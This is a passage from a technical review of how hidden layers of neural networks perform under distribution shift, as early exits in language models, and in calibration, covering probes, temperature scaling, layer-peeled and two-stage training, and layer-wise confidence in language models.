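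This drop depended heavily on how the network was trained. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes, testing each network on eight other datasets. They divided the accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer, so 100% means that no earlier layer was more accurate. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, meaning a ratio below 80%, and four had practically none. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the average ratio from 64% to 78%. Training on more classes and at higher resolution also helped. In one network, accuracy on other datasets began to fall at layer 9 after training on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and at layer 13 after training on images of 224 by 224.

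Most of the evidence for the tunnel came from small images with few classes. Among the widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in ResNet-50.

When a large model is trained on very broad collections, its last layers are not trained specifically for the user's classes, so a hidden layer may predict those classes better. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models. In a version of DINOv3 with 307 million weights, a probe on the final layer classified 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a probe at the best location in the network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate. On Quickdraw, a collection of sketches, the final-layer probe reached 61.0% and the best location was 7 points higher.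 Across 18 image collections, the gain tended to be larger where the final-layer probe made more errors (rank correlation 0.87).

Odonnat and colleagues also fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption grew, the best location moved to earlier layers and its advantage increased. They probed the output of every internal step within each transformer layer, and the choice of step mattered as well as the choice of layer. In vision models, choosing the best layer but always reading its ordinary output recovered on average 32% of the possible gain. Reading the final layer's feed-forward activations, an internal step of that layer, recovered 42% without any search over layers.

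### The same classes in changed images

Uselis and Oh kept the classes fixed and changed the images. They used public models, mostly ResNets and vision transformers, and left their weights frozen. Their text counts nine datasets, but their table lists ten, of four kinds:

- In CMNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In training, the digit's colour predicts the label better than its shape does. In the test, colour has nothing to do with the label.
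- In Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, some combinations are rare in training, such as blond men in CelebA's photographs of celebrities. The score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination does worst.
- CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C add noise, blur and other damage to the images.
- Four variants of ImageNet change the style of the images, for example to silhouettes.

Uselis and Oh fitted a linear probe, which they call an Intermediate Layer Classifier, on every layer before the last hidden layer. They compared the best of these with a probe on the last hidden layer, a common remedy known as last-layer retraining. Both methods replace the network's own output layer.

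In their few-shot design, the probes learn from labelled examples of the changed data. With all the examples available, the best hidden layer of a ResNet beat last-layer retraining by 16.8 points on CMNIST, 6.3 on CIFAR-10C, 1.6 on CIFAR-100C and 6.3 on MultiCelebA. For vision transformers, the differences were much smaller, at +1.1 on CMNIST, +1.3 on CIFAR-10C and −0.2 on CIFAR-100C. Hidden layers helped more when labels were scarce, and a ResNet's best hidden layer led by 27 points with at most 3% of the MultiCelebA examples.

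On CIFAR-10C, layer 6 of a ResNet was still more accurate than layer 8 after Uselis and Oh compressed every layer to 512 features, at 74.6% against 69.9%. They compressed the layers to test whether earlier ones did better only because they have more features, 8,192 at layer 5 against 512 at layer 8.

In the zero-shot design, the probes learn only from the network's original training data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of ResNets, in per cent, for both designs on the three datasets with rare combinations.

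| Dataset | Original data, last hidden layer | Original data, best earlier layer | Changed data, last hidden layer | Changed data, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

With only the original data, choosing an earlier layer raised accuracy by 26 points on CelebA. The gains were smaller for other kinds of change. They were 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10C, and on CIFAR-100C they were 3 points for ResNet-18 and 1 point for the vision transformer. They were about 2 points on silhouettes and on images with conflicting shape and texture, and less than 1 point on the other two ImageNet variants.

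Uselis and Oh attribute the advantage to the stability of earlier features. For each group of images, they compared the average distance between training and test examples with the average distance among the training examples. For rare groups, the mismatch between these two distances was largest in the last hidden layer. This fits the accuracy results but doesn't prove that instability causes the errors.

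Work on last-layer retraining gives a reason for caution about neural collapse as another explanation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) expected retraining to work by undoing neural collapse, but on four standard datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. Retraining helped when the retraining data had a better balance of groups than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Better balance probably explains much of the jump in the table from the original data to the changed data, since Uselis and Oh balanced the groups in the changed data.

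### Choosing the layer

The zero-shot figures assume that one has labelled examples of the changed data for choosing the layer. For the three datasets in the table, these are the same held-out images from which the few-shot probes got their training examples. Fitting a probe on those images can give better results than using them only to choose a layer. On CelebA, a probe on even the last hidden layer reaches 88.6%, compared with 82.0% for the best zero-shot layer.

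Uselis and Oh reply that using a few examples of the changed data for design choices is common practice in this field, so doing the same makes the comparison with other methods fair. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but someone without such examples still has to choose a layer. Labelled images of the familiar kind are a poor substitute, because accuracy on them peaks at or near the last hidden layer, so anyone using them would usually choose a layer there.

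Always using the layer just before the last hidden layer avoids the problem, at least in part. Uselis and Oh report that this layer usually outperforms the last hidden layer. In the zero-shot test on Waterbirds, it reached 86.7%, almost matching the chosen layer's 87.1%. On CIFAR-10C, the same rule would have captured little of the gain. In a few-shot test with ResNet-18, the last hidden layer reached 70.3%, the layer before it 70.8% and the one before that 75.7%.

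Choosing the layer with the best test score tends to overstate that layer's accuracy. Suppose twelve layers are each right 80% of the time, and the test has 1,000 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the layers' sampling errors were independent, the best of the twelve scores would be about 2 points too high on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all layers are tested on the same images and tend to make the same mistakes.

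Uselis and Oh chose layers on the test set in two cases: for the few-shot gains with all examples available, and for the ImageNet variants. If this inflated the gains by a point or two, it would hardly matter for the 16.8-point gain on CMNIST, but it could account for the whole 0.34-point gain on ImageNet-R. On MultiCelebA, the gain was 6.3 points when the layer was chosen on the test set, but 3.2 points in the table's few-shot comparison, where it was not. The two comparisons may also differ in other ways.

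When labels are too scarce for separate sets, nested cross-validation uses the same examples in turn to fit the probe, choose the layer and test it, but tests each chosen layer only on examples that weren't used to choose it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which probes vision-language models for signs of a correct answer, treats a peak picked from layer-by-layer curves as exploratory because it lacks this separation. Odonnat and colleagues describe their best-location gains as an upper bound, since finding the best location requires access to test results. They propose fixed locations instead, such as 60% of the way through the network for language models, which recovers 86% of the possible gain on average. But they also used test results to choose these locations, so testing them on new models and datasets would be fairer.

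### Language models, one answer at a time

For a language model, the measured accuracy of a hidden layer depends greatly on the method used to read out its prediction. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) applies the logit lens to Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, on 5,000 prompts. The top token matched the model's final choice on two prompts at layer 20, on 32% of prompts at layer 32 and on 78% at layer 35. These figures measure agreement with the final output, so a hidden layer's prediction counts as a mismatch when it is right and the final output is wrong. A low score may also be due to the lens rather than the layer.

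Trained readouts with fewer possible answers do far better in the middle of a network. *FunDM* (2026) tests small answer heads for multiple-choice questions, attached to a frozen language model. At layer 20, a little over half the model's depth, the heads kept 94–95% of the full model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 75–76% at layer 16. Harder questions needed more depth. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the layer-20 heads kept only 86–88%. Training the heads on more questions raised their average accuracy by about one point but did not close the gap with the full model.

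Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how often a hidden layer gives an acceptable next token. He fitted a tuned-lens readout and counted a token as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, acceptance rose from 62% at layer 10 to 69% at layer 16 and 79% at layer 21. In a smaller model, a larger readout with an extra hidden layer raised acceptance on new text only from 63.8% to 64.5%, though it fitted its training text far better.

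### Why generated text falls apart

Kaplan tested whether an acceptance rate of 70% is high enough to generate usable text. He took a 24-layer model and produced every token from layer 12, without running the upper layers. He then measured the text's perplexity under the full model, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. Text from the full model had a perplexity of 1.70, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.59. Text from layer 12 had a perplexity of 178, or a typical probability below 0.006. The layer-12 text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens.

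This happens because a wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, whereas a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question affects only that question. If errors were independent, an acceptance rate of 70% would give a 0.7⁸, or about 6%, chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row. Even at 99%, a 200-token answer would have only a 13% chance of containing no unacceptable token. But the errors aren't independent. Kaplan had fitted the readout to text from the full model, so each error made the readout less reliable by moving the text further from what it was fitted to.

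Kaplan tested this explanation by refitting the readout on 2,494 positions from the model's own degenerate text, with the full model's choices as the targets. Perplexity fell from 178 to 16.0, so the unfamiliar text was a large part of the problem. But the output still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens. He concludes that errors compound even when the readout has learned from drifting text.

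The text stayed coherent because the model ran its remaining layers and used the final output whenever the readout's confidence was below a threshold. This gave a perplexity of 3.2 with half the full network's computation. Running the full network on a fixed schedule, regardless of the readout's confidence, gave 14.4 with the same amount of computation.

Low perplexity does not guarantee right answers. Kaplan gave sixty arithmetic problems to each of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Each model solved all sixty when it ran all its layers. With exits at half depth and a confidence threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. The model that solved 12 had an acceptance rate of 87% on this kind of text, the highest of the seven kinds he tried. Most of a 200-token solution is routine wording, and perhaps five tokens carry the answer, so errors in those five barely change the average.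 Asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the model with early exits wrote a plausible introduction and then gave the distance as 1,000 miles.

### Questions about photographs

A yes/no question avoids the feedback because the model gives one answer and stops. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested early exits on such questions in *Believing Is Seeing*, using three 32-layer LLaVA models, which answer questions about images. Each question came with two photographs, one for which the right answer was yes and one for which it was no, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

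They applied the logit lens at layer 20 and took the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". One model leaned so strongly towards one of the two answers that the raw difference was a poor guide, so they subtracted the median difference across all questions. The model then stopped at layer 20 if the remaining difference was large enough.

When Vankadaru and DuTell set the rule so that 90% of questions exited at layer 20, the early answers in the three models were right 58.2%, 58.7% and 59.4% of the time, compared with 57.8%, 58.5% and 58.8% for the full models on the same questions. Exits at layer 16 were 1.8 to 3.3 points less accurate than the full models. An exit at layer 20 skips 12 of the 32 layers, so the models save about 19% of the computation in their layers if half the questions exit there. Vankadaru and DuTell took layer 20 from their earlier work on one of the models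 and did not tune it again, which avoids most of the selection problem.

The comparison is not very demanding, because the full models were less than 10 points better than guessing. When the photograph contradicted the answer the model would have given without it, layer 20 followed the photograph more often than the final output did, by 6.8, 1.6 and 7.0 points. The last layers moved these answers back towards the ones the model would have given without the photograph. Since overall accuracy was about the same, layer 20 must have done worse on the other questions.

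Although layer 20 was as accurate as the final output, its confidence was slightly worse at ranking errors below correct answers in all three models. Vankadaru and DuTell ranked each readout's answers from most to least confident and averaged the error rate as they moved down the list, so errors near the bottom give a lower score. Layer 20 scored 0.348 to 0.368, the final output 0.335 to 0.357, and a random order 0.418 to 0.436.

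Temperature scaling changes a readout's confidence without changing its answers, so a layer chosen for its accuracy may still be badly overconfident or underconfident. The 26-point gain on CelebA would be the same whether the probe's confidence in its remaining errors was 0.55 or 0.99.

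## Calibration of hidden layers in image classifiers

Some researchers think that the last layers of an image classifier add little accuracy and spoil the confidence. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training continues long after the network classifies its training images correctly.
2. During this time, the top layers draw the examples of each class closer and closer together.
3. An easy photograph and a hard one then get nearly the same features, so nothing in the top layer marks the hard one as doubtful.
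4. Confidence computed from these features is wrong in a way that no correction after training can repair.

If the argument holds, a readout on an earlier layer should have more reliable confidence than the final output, even after temperature scaling of both.

The effect of long training has the most support. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that the NLL on new images usually starts to rise first, and the network then becomes overconfident. Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that networks are typically well calibrated on their training images, and that calibration error increases no more than classification error does between training images and new ones. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly with an average confidence of 0.99. If it is just as confident on new images but classifies only 75% of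 them correctly, it is overconfident by 24 points, just under the 25-point drop in accuracy. Temperature scaling might remove this overconfidence, so the claim that no correction can repair the damage needs separate evidence.

### Calibration error before and after correction

In the first section's example, 60 predictions had a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, the other 40 had a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60, and the ECE was 0.11. If there are only two classes, the temperature with the lowest NLL is about 2.1. It lowers the confidences to 0.80 and 0.57 and the ECE to 0.013. Some error remains because the more confident group would be calibrated at a temperature of 2.1 and the other group at 1.5.

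The 0.11 applies to someone who has to use the network's confidence uncorrected, and the 0.013 to someone who can fit a temperature on labelled held-out images. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, call one network more calibratable than another if it is better calibrated after both have had the same kind of correction. They mostly used temperature scaling, and got similar results with vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for each class.

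Calibration error before and after temperature scaling can rank training methods in opposite orders. Label smoothing trains a network on softened labels. With 100 classes, for example, the target might be 0.901 for the true class and 0.001 for each of the others. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* that label smoothing cut the uncorrected ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 14.4% to 4.3%. After temperature scaling, however, Wang and Zhang measured a higher ECE on CIFAR-100 with label smoothing (4.4%) than with standard training (2.6%).

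Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, shows the same conflict. As Wang and Zhang increased it in a ResNet-18, the uncorrected ECE first fell and then rose. The corrected ECE rose throughout, although it was almost always lower than the uncorrected one. Guo and colleagues had recommended weight decay to improve calibration, but that advice is sound only if the confidence won't be corrected afterwards.

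### A U-shaped curve with depth

To find where in the network the corrected error arises, Wang and Zhang trained image classifiers of several depths on CIFAR-100, using 19 strengths of weight decay. They froze each network and trained linear probes on the features at many depths, all in the same way for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then fitted a temperature to each probe on 5,000 held-out images and measured the ECE with 15 bins.

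Accuracy rose with depth and then flattened out, as in the tunnels that Masarczyk and colleagues described. The corrected ECE was high in the early layers, fell towards the middle of the network and rose sharply in the last few layers. In ResNet-18, the probe at layer 17 was on average only 0.14 percentage points more accurate than the probe at layer 15, but clearly worse calibrated. The late rise in ECE took up a larger share of the layers in VGG-11, a shallower network. On CIFAR-10, the rise started at the same layers but was smaller.

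At layers 11 and 13 of ResNet-18, all the networks had nearly the same corrected ECE, regardless of the strength of weight decay. At layers 15 and 17, corrected ECE increased more in the networks with more weight decay. This suggests that the harm from weight decay happens in the top layers.

Probes on early layers, at the left of the curve, misclassify many images, and temperature scaling doesn't bring their confidence in line with their accuracy. This may be partly because the probes are so large. Wang and Zhang used every feature of a layer without averaging, so a probe on a layer with 64 grids of 32 by 32 has more than 6.5 million weights to fit on 45,000 images. The high error may come from memorising the training images rather than from the layer.

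### Whether compression is to blame

Wang and Zhang attribute the rise at the end of the curve to over-compression, meaning that the top layers discard too much information about the image. They tested this by training a small decoder to reconstruct the image from each layer's features, where a larger reconstruction error indicates that the layer has kept less information. The error grew with depth and jumped in the last few layers, where the corrected ECE also jumped, and more weight decay made both jumps larger. A second estimate, based on the number of bits needed to store the features at a given precision, gave a similar result for the last hidden layer.

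This supports the claim that the top layers compress, but it doesn't directly test whether they erase the difference between easy and hard examples. For example, a layer that drops the colour of the grass behind a cat makes the image harder to reconstruct without losing any information about how uncertain the label "cat" is.

Temperature scaling could still correct calibration even if all differences between easy and hard examples disappeared. Suppose the network gave every new photograph a confidence of 0.99 and was right on 77% of them. One temperature could lower every confidence to 0.77, which would make the ECE zero, but the confidence would be as uninformative as that of the base-rate readout. Temperature scaling fails when different predictions need different temperatures, which is more likely when compression is partial or uneven.

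In Wang and Zhang's own results, the compressed network can be worse by ECE but better by NLL. On CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay raised one network's corrected ECE from 2.61% to 4.60% but lowered its corrected NLL from 0.99 to 0.92. Its accuracy rose by 3.5 points, which probably explains the better NLL. Someone who cares about the probabilities as a whole would prefer the network trained with stronger weight decay, despite its higher ECE.

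Other researchers have compressed features on purpose and obtained better calibration. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) compares methods that penalise a network for keeping information about the input beyond what the label requires. These methods improved ECE over ordinary training, and the paper's own method had the best average ECE over five datasets. So compression alone doesn't harm calibration. The difference may lie in what the network discards, or in the random noise that these methods usually add to the features during training, which discourages extreme scores.

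### Freezing the top layers early

Wang and Zhang's strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they stopped updating a network's top layers partway through training and kept training the layers below. Freezing the top layers early gave better corrected calibration but lower accuracy than freezing them late. Some choices beat full training on the two measures taken together, such as freezing layer 16 of ResNet-18 and all layers above it before epoch 30 of 350.

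Progressively layer-peeled training (PLP) turns this idea into a schedule, because the best choice was hard to find. It divides the layers into $K$ groups and the training into $K$ phases, and freezes one more group after each phase, starting from the top. With 11 groups and equal phases, the last layer is trained for about 32 of the 350 epochs, and the first group is trained throughout.

The table shows averages over five runs for one of the two networks they compared. ECE and NLL are after temperature scaling.

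| Training | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.83 | 94.4 | 2.61 | 73.8 | 0.99 |
| Stronger weight decay | 1.03 | 95.1 | 4.60 | 77.3 | 0.92 |
| Label smoothing | 1.46 | 94.7 | 4.41 | 76.2 | 1.05 |
| Layer-peeled | 0.58 | 94.5 | 0.93 | 75.5 | 0.86 |

The layer-peeled networks also used the stronger weight decay, so the second row is the fairest comparison. PLP cut the corrected ECE on CIFAR-100 by four-fifths but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other network, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, standard training already gave a corrected ECE of 0.44% in the first network, and PLP raised it to 0.55%.

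In layer-peeled networks, the rise at the end of the curve largely disappeared. The top layers also contributed more to accuracy, with layer 17 of ResNet-18 scoring 2.36 points higher than layer 15. This shows that long training of the top layers causes much of the damage to calibratability in these networks. We can't conclude from this that the damage comes from lost information about difficulty, because PLP changes the features of every layer.

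### Keeping the features and replacing the top

Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, attributed poor calibration to training the features and the classifier together. They first train a network normally, then freeze its convolutional layers, replace the layers on top with three new fully connected ones, and train only these on the same images. In a variational version, the new layers output a distribution of features for each image instead of a single point. A penalty pulls these distributions towards a common bell curve, and the network averages its predictions over ten random draws.

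The table gives their results for a Wide ResNet, with ECE in per cent over ten bins.

| Dataset | Original ECE | With a temperature | Two-stage ECE | Variational two-stage ECE | Original accuracy (%) | Two-stage accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.88 | 4.40 | 2.18 | 1.27 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.74 | 15.24 | 7.07 | 5.83 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| SVHN | 3.48 | 1.88 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

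These results count against a strong form of the over-compression argument. The frozen layers keep whatever compression they had, yet their features allowed much better calibrated confidence than the original top layers gave. Jordahn and Olmos suggest that when all the layers train together, the network can lower its loss by moving training examples ever further from the boundary between classes. A new classifier on frozen features can't move the examples, so it is less able to inflate its confidence.

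The different shape of the new top layers does not explain the improvement. Jordahn and Olmos trained a network of that shape in one stage on CIFAR-10, and its ECE was 6.74%, no better than the original network's. The improvement also appeared in a vision transformer, where ECE fell from 13.71% to 1.78% and accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. A small network that had not overfitted its training images was already well calibrated. Its ECE fell only from 1.04% to 0.76%, and its accuracy dropped by 1.7 points.

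The comparison favours two-stage training in two ways. Jordahn and Olmos tried six sizes for the last hidden layer and reported the best. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.4% for the smallest size and between 2.1% and 4.0% for the other five. The temperature baseline also looks weak. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 15.24%, while Wang and Zhang's corrected networks had 2.6% to 2.7% with standard training, and Guo and colleagues reached 1.26%. Different networks explain some of this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the fitted temperature was far from the best one. Jordahn and Olmos didn't fit a temperature to the two-stage networks, so their results give little evidence about calibratability.

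Two-stage training roughly halved the ECE on corrupted CIFAR images, but it did not consistently improve the detection of OOD inputs. The AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.874 in the CIFAR-10 network and rose from 0.785 to 0.823 in the CIFAR-100 network.

### What later work found

Later studies agree that the way the top layers are trained affects confidence, but they disagree about how well the 2024 remedies work. *A Reproducibility Study of Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers* (Khodaverdian et al., 2025) confirmed the claims for two-stage training and found that it transfers to other architectures. Calibration improved further when the first stage used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.

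Ni and colleagues found much smaller gains. Averaged over four networks on CIFAR-100, the uncorrected ECE was 15.0% for ordinary training, 12.4% for two-stage training and 9.2% for layer-peeled training. On CIFAR-10, two-stage training was slightly worse than ordinary training, at 4.3% against 4.0%. They used one random seed. They also did not fit temperatures, so their experiment is a poor test of layer-peeled training, which is meant to make later correction work better.

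The length of the second stage may explain part of the disagreement over two-stage training. Jordahn and Olmos stopped the second stage early, and their new layers reached the lowest validation loss after about 1.2 epochs on average. Ni and colleagues trained theirs for 40 epochs at a high learning rate of 0.1. If a new classifier also becomes overconfident when it trains for too long, the longer schedule could have undone the benefit.

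To keep the new classifier from overfitting, their own remedy freezes the features and randomly switches off some of the classifier's weights in each epoch. It adjusts how many it switches off according to the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-100, the average ECE over the four networks fell to 2.3%.

In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) calibrate a network without a second stage. The simplest version of their method, COG-FC, trains the whole network at once but gives the final layer a learning rate 100 times lower on CIFAR-100 and 20 times lower on CIFAR-10. They treat the slowly trained final layer as the calibrator that the rest of the network adapts to. Like layer-peeling, this limits how far the top of the network can train.

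With a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, COG-FC reached 70.5% accuracy and an ECE of 8.0%, compared with 65.0% and 26.6% for ordinary training. Fitting a temperature to the ordinary network lowered its ECE only to 18.9%. On CIFAR-10, COG-FC's slow final layer did no better than a temperature. Both gave an NLL of 0.38, and COG-FC lost about half a point of accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues also re-ran two-stage training, which reached only 52.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

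Besides having a slow final layer, the COG-FC networks trained with a main learning rate ten times that of the ordinary ones, and the paper describes cutting that rate tenfold every ten epochs only for the COG runs. After 30 epochs, such a network hardly changes. Since long training produces overconfidence, the schedule might account for some of the gain. The results under distribution shift were mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COG-FC was 68.8% accurate and the ordinary network 74.3%, and temperature scaling gave a better NLL (1.19) than COG-FC (1.57). On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, COG-FC had the better NLL of the two, 2.88 against 3.32.

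### Probes on frozen encoders

Many engineers now download a large network trained on a broad collection of images, freeze it and fit only a probe on the features it produces. The frozen network is called an encoder. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) measured the calibration of such probes for 16 encoders on four collections of satellite and aerial images. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with untrained filters. The probes read each encoder's output features, so the study does not compare layers at different depths.

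On clean images, the choice of encoder hardly affected calibration. The average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite encoders, 0.038 for the photograph encoders and 0.039 for the untrained baseline. The baseline was about 10 points less accurate than the others, so good calibration in a probe is not evidence of good features.

Differences appeared under artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur. Under medium cloud cover, the third of five levels, accuracy averaged over all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34. The average ECE rose to 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the photograph encoders, and almost every probe was overconfident. A temperature fitted on 400 clean images did not help, as the errors were then 0.40 and 0.25.

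The encoder that was best calibrated on clean images was usually not the best calibrated on cloudy ones. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are identical, and is about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the calibration rankings on clean and cloudy images it was 0.07, so the rankings agreed on roughly 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders. For accuracy it was 0.39. Reducing the training data for the probes also changed the calibration ranking more than the accuracy ranking. When Lehmann and colleagues used 1% of the data instead of 75%, τ was 0.28 for calibration and 0.75 for accuracy.

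Their explanation for the overconfidence resembles the over-compression argument. The satellite encoders' features changed less when clouds or noise degraded an image, and their variation was concentrated in about 13 directions, compared with 31 for the photograph encoders. If the features barely change, little would lower the probe's confidence. About 14% of the satellite encoders' predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose features had changed more than the median, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. But the satellite encoder Panopticon also had stable features and was the least overconfident, making such errors in 3% of its predictions. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the training images may not be the cause.

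Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear probe on the same features with a Gaussian process, a classifier that keeps a range of plausible functions instead of one. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. An ECE for "the features of layer 15" therefore depends on the probe as well as the encoder.

### Changing one thing at a time

When a probe on a hidden layer has a lower ECE than the network's final output, the difference may come from the probe rather than the layer, because the probe is a new classifier and is often fitted on new data. The table shows what each method changes compared with the original output.

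| Method | New classifier | Held-out data for fitting | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | Yes | No |
| Matrix scaling | Yes, on the raw scores | Yes | No |
| Two-stage training | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and Zhang's probes | Yes | For the temperature only | Yes |
| Probe on a hidden layer, fitted on held-out images | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probabilistic skip connections of Jimenez and Katzfuss also change both the layer and the type of classifier. Wang and Zhang's curve is better controlled than a comparison with the final output, because each point comes from a new linear probe trained on the same schedule, but the number of features still differs between layers. Uselis and Oh controlled for this by compressing every layer to the same number of features, but they measured accuracy rather than calibration.

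Matrix scaling shows how much new data can improve calibration without using an earlier layer. It fits a new linear classifier on the network's final raw scores, using held-out images. For CIFAR-10, Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted the classifier's 110 parameters on 10,000 images. The ECE of the ordinary ResNet-101 fell from 7.4% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose slightly. The network's final scores therefore still held enough information to correct its poor calibration, contrary to the last step of the over-compression argument.

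For CIFAR-100, the same method has 10,100 parameters, and there were only 2,500 held-out images to fit them on. The fitting failed, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 46.4%, and the ECE rose from 26.6% to 50.2%. A linear probe on 512 hidden features has about five times as many parameters, so a bad result from such a probe could also be due to too few images.

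## Calibration layer by layer in language models

Most layer-by-layer studies of language models use the logit lens, which, unlike a probe, doesn't require training a new classifier on new data. Some of these studies define a hidden layer's confidence as the probability it assigns to its own most probable answer, while others use the probability it assigns to the model's final answer.

### Own answer or final answer

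Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and 60 of its final answers are right. At layer 15, the readout gives every option a probability of about 0.25, with a tiny lead for one of them. That leading option is right on 25 questions, so the layer's confidence in its own answers is well calibrated. But the layer also gives the model's final answers a probability of about 0.25, and 60% of those are right, so its ECE measured on the final answers is about 0.35.

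At layer 25, the readout's top answer matches the final answer on 80 questions. The readout gives that answer a probability of 0.7, and it is right on 56 of them. On the other 20 questions, the readout gives 0.6 to a different answer and 0.2 to the final one. The different answer is right on four of these questions, and the final answer is right on another four.

| Readout | Own answers right | ECE for own answers | ECE for final answers |
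|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 25 of 100 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Layer 25 | 60 of 100 | 0.08 | 0 |

Layer 25 is as accurate as the final output, but it is overconfident on the 20 questions where the two disagree. Its confidence in its own answers there is 0.6, and only 4 of the 20 are right. The same readout has no calibration error when its confidence is used as the probability that the final answer is right.

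If the model stops at layer 25, the user gets that layer's answer, so the layer's confidence should estimate the chance that its own answer is right. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead chose to estimate the chance that the final answer is right, because they wanted a warning signal for a model that runs all its layers and shows the user only the final answer.

The shape of the ECE curve across layers depends on whether ECE is computed for each layer's own answers or for the model's final answers. An early layer is unsure and rarely right, so the ECE for its own answers can be low, and it can then rise in later layers when confidence grows faster than accuracy. The ECE for the final answers usually starts high, because early layers give those answers very little probability. The two curves meet once a layer's answers are the same as the final ones.

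### Confidence that overshoots and comes back

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured each layer's confidence in its own answer. They tested four open models (Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B), mainly on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. For every layer they computed accuracy, ECE and maximum calibration error (the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin).

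In Phi-2, whose last layer is number 31, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from random guessing until about layer 22, then rose quickly until it levelled off around layer 26. The ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and fell over the last three layers, while accuracy barely changed. Joshi and colleagues call this fall the confidence correction phase. The other three models showed the same pattern on MMLU, although the size of the correction and the number of layers involved varied.

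The pattern was less clear on other tasks. On two-option tests of grammar, everyday cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions, accuracy kept improving through the layers, so Joshi and colleagues could not separate improvements in confidence from improvements in accuracy. Calibration on the film reviews improved steadily without an overshoot. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, confidence was often too low, especially in earlier layers.

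The correction may work through directions in the hidden vector that barely affect the output matrix's scores. Adding to the vector along such a direction makes it longer without favouring any token. The final rescaling then shrinks the rest of the vector, which lowers confidence much as a temperature above 1 does. To test this, Joshi and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% or 15% of the output matrix's components that have the least effect. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration error rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, so these components seem to play only a small part.

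They then looked for a direction that the last layers add to the hidden vector. With $A_i$ for the vector after layer $i$, they averaged the last three updates, each scaled to length one:

$$\hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{3}(c_{29} + c_{30} + c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1} \rVert}.$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat{c}$ to Phi-2's hidden vector lowered both calibration errors without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. Similar directions for Mistral-7B and the two LLaMA models gave no consistent improvement.

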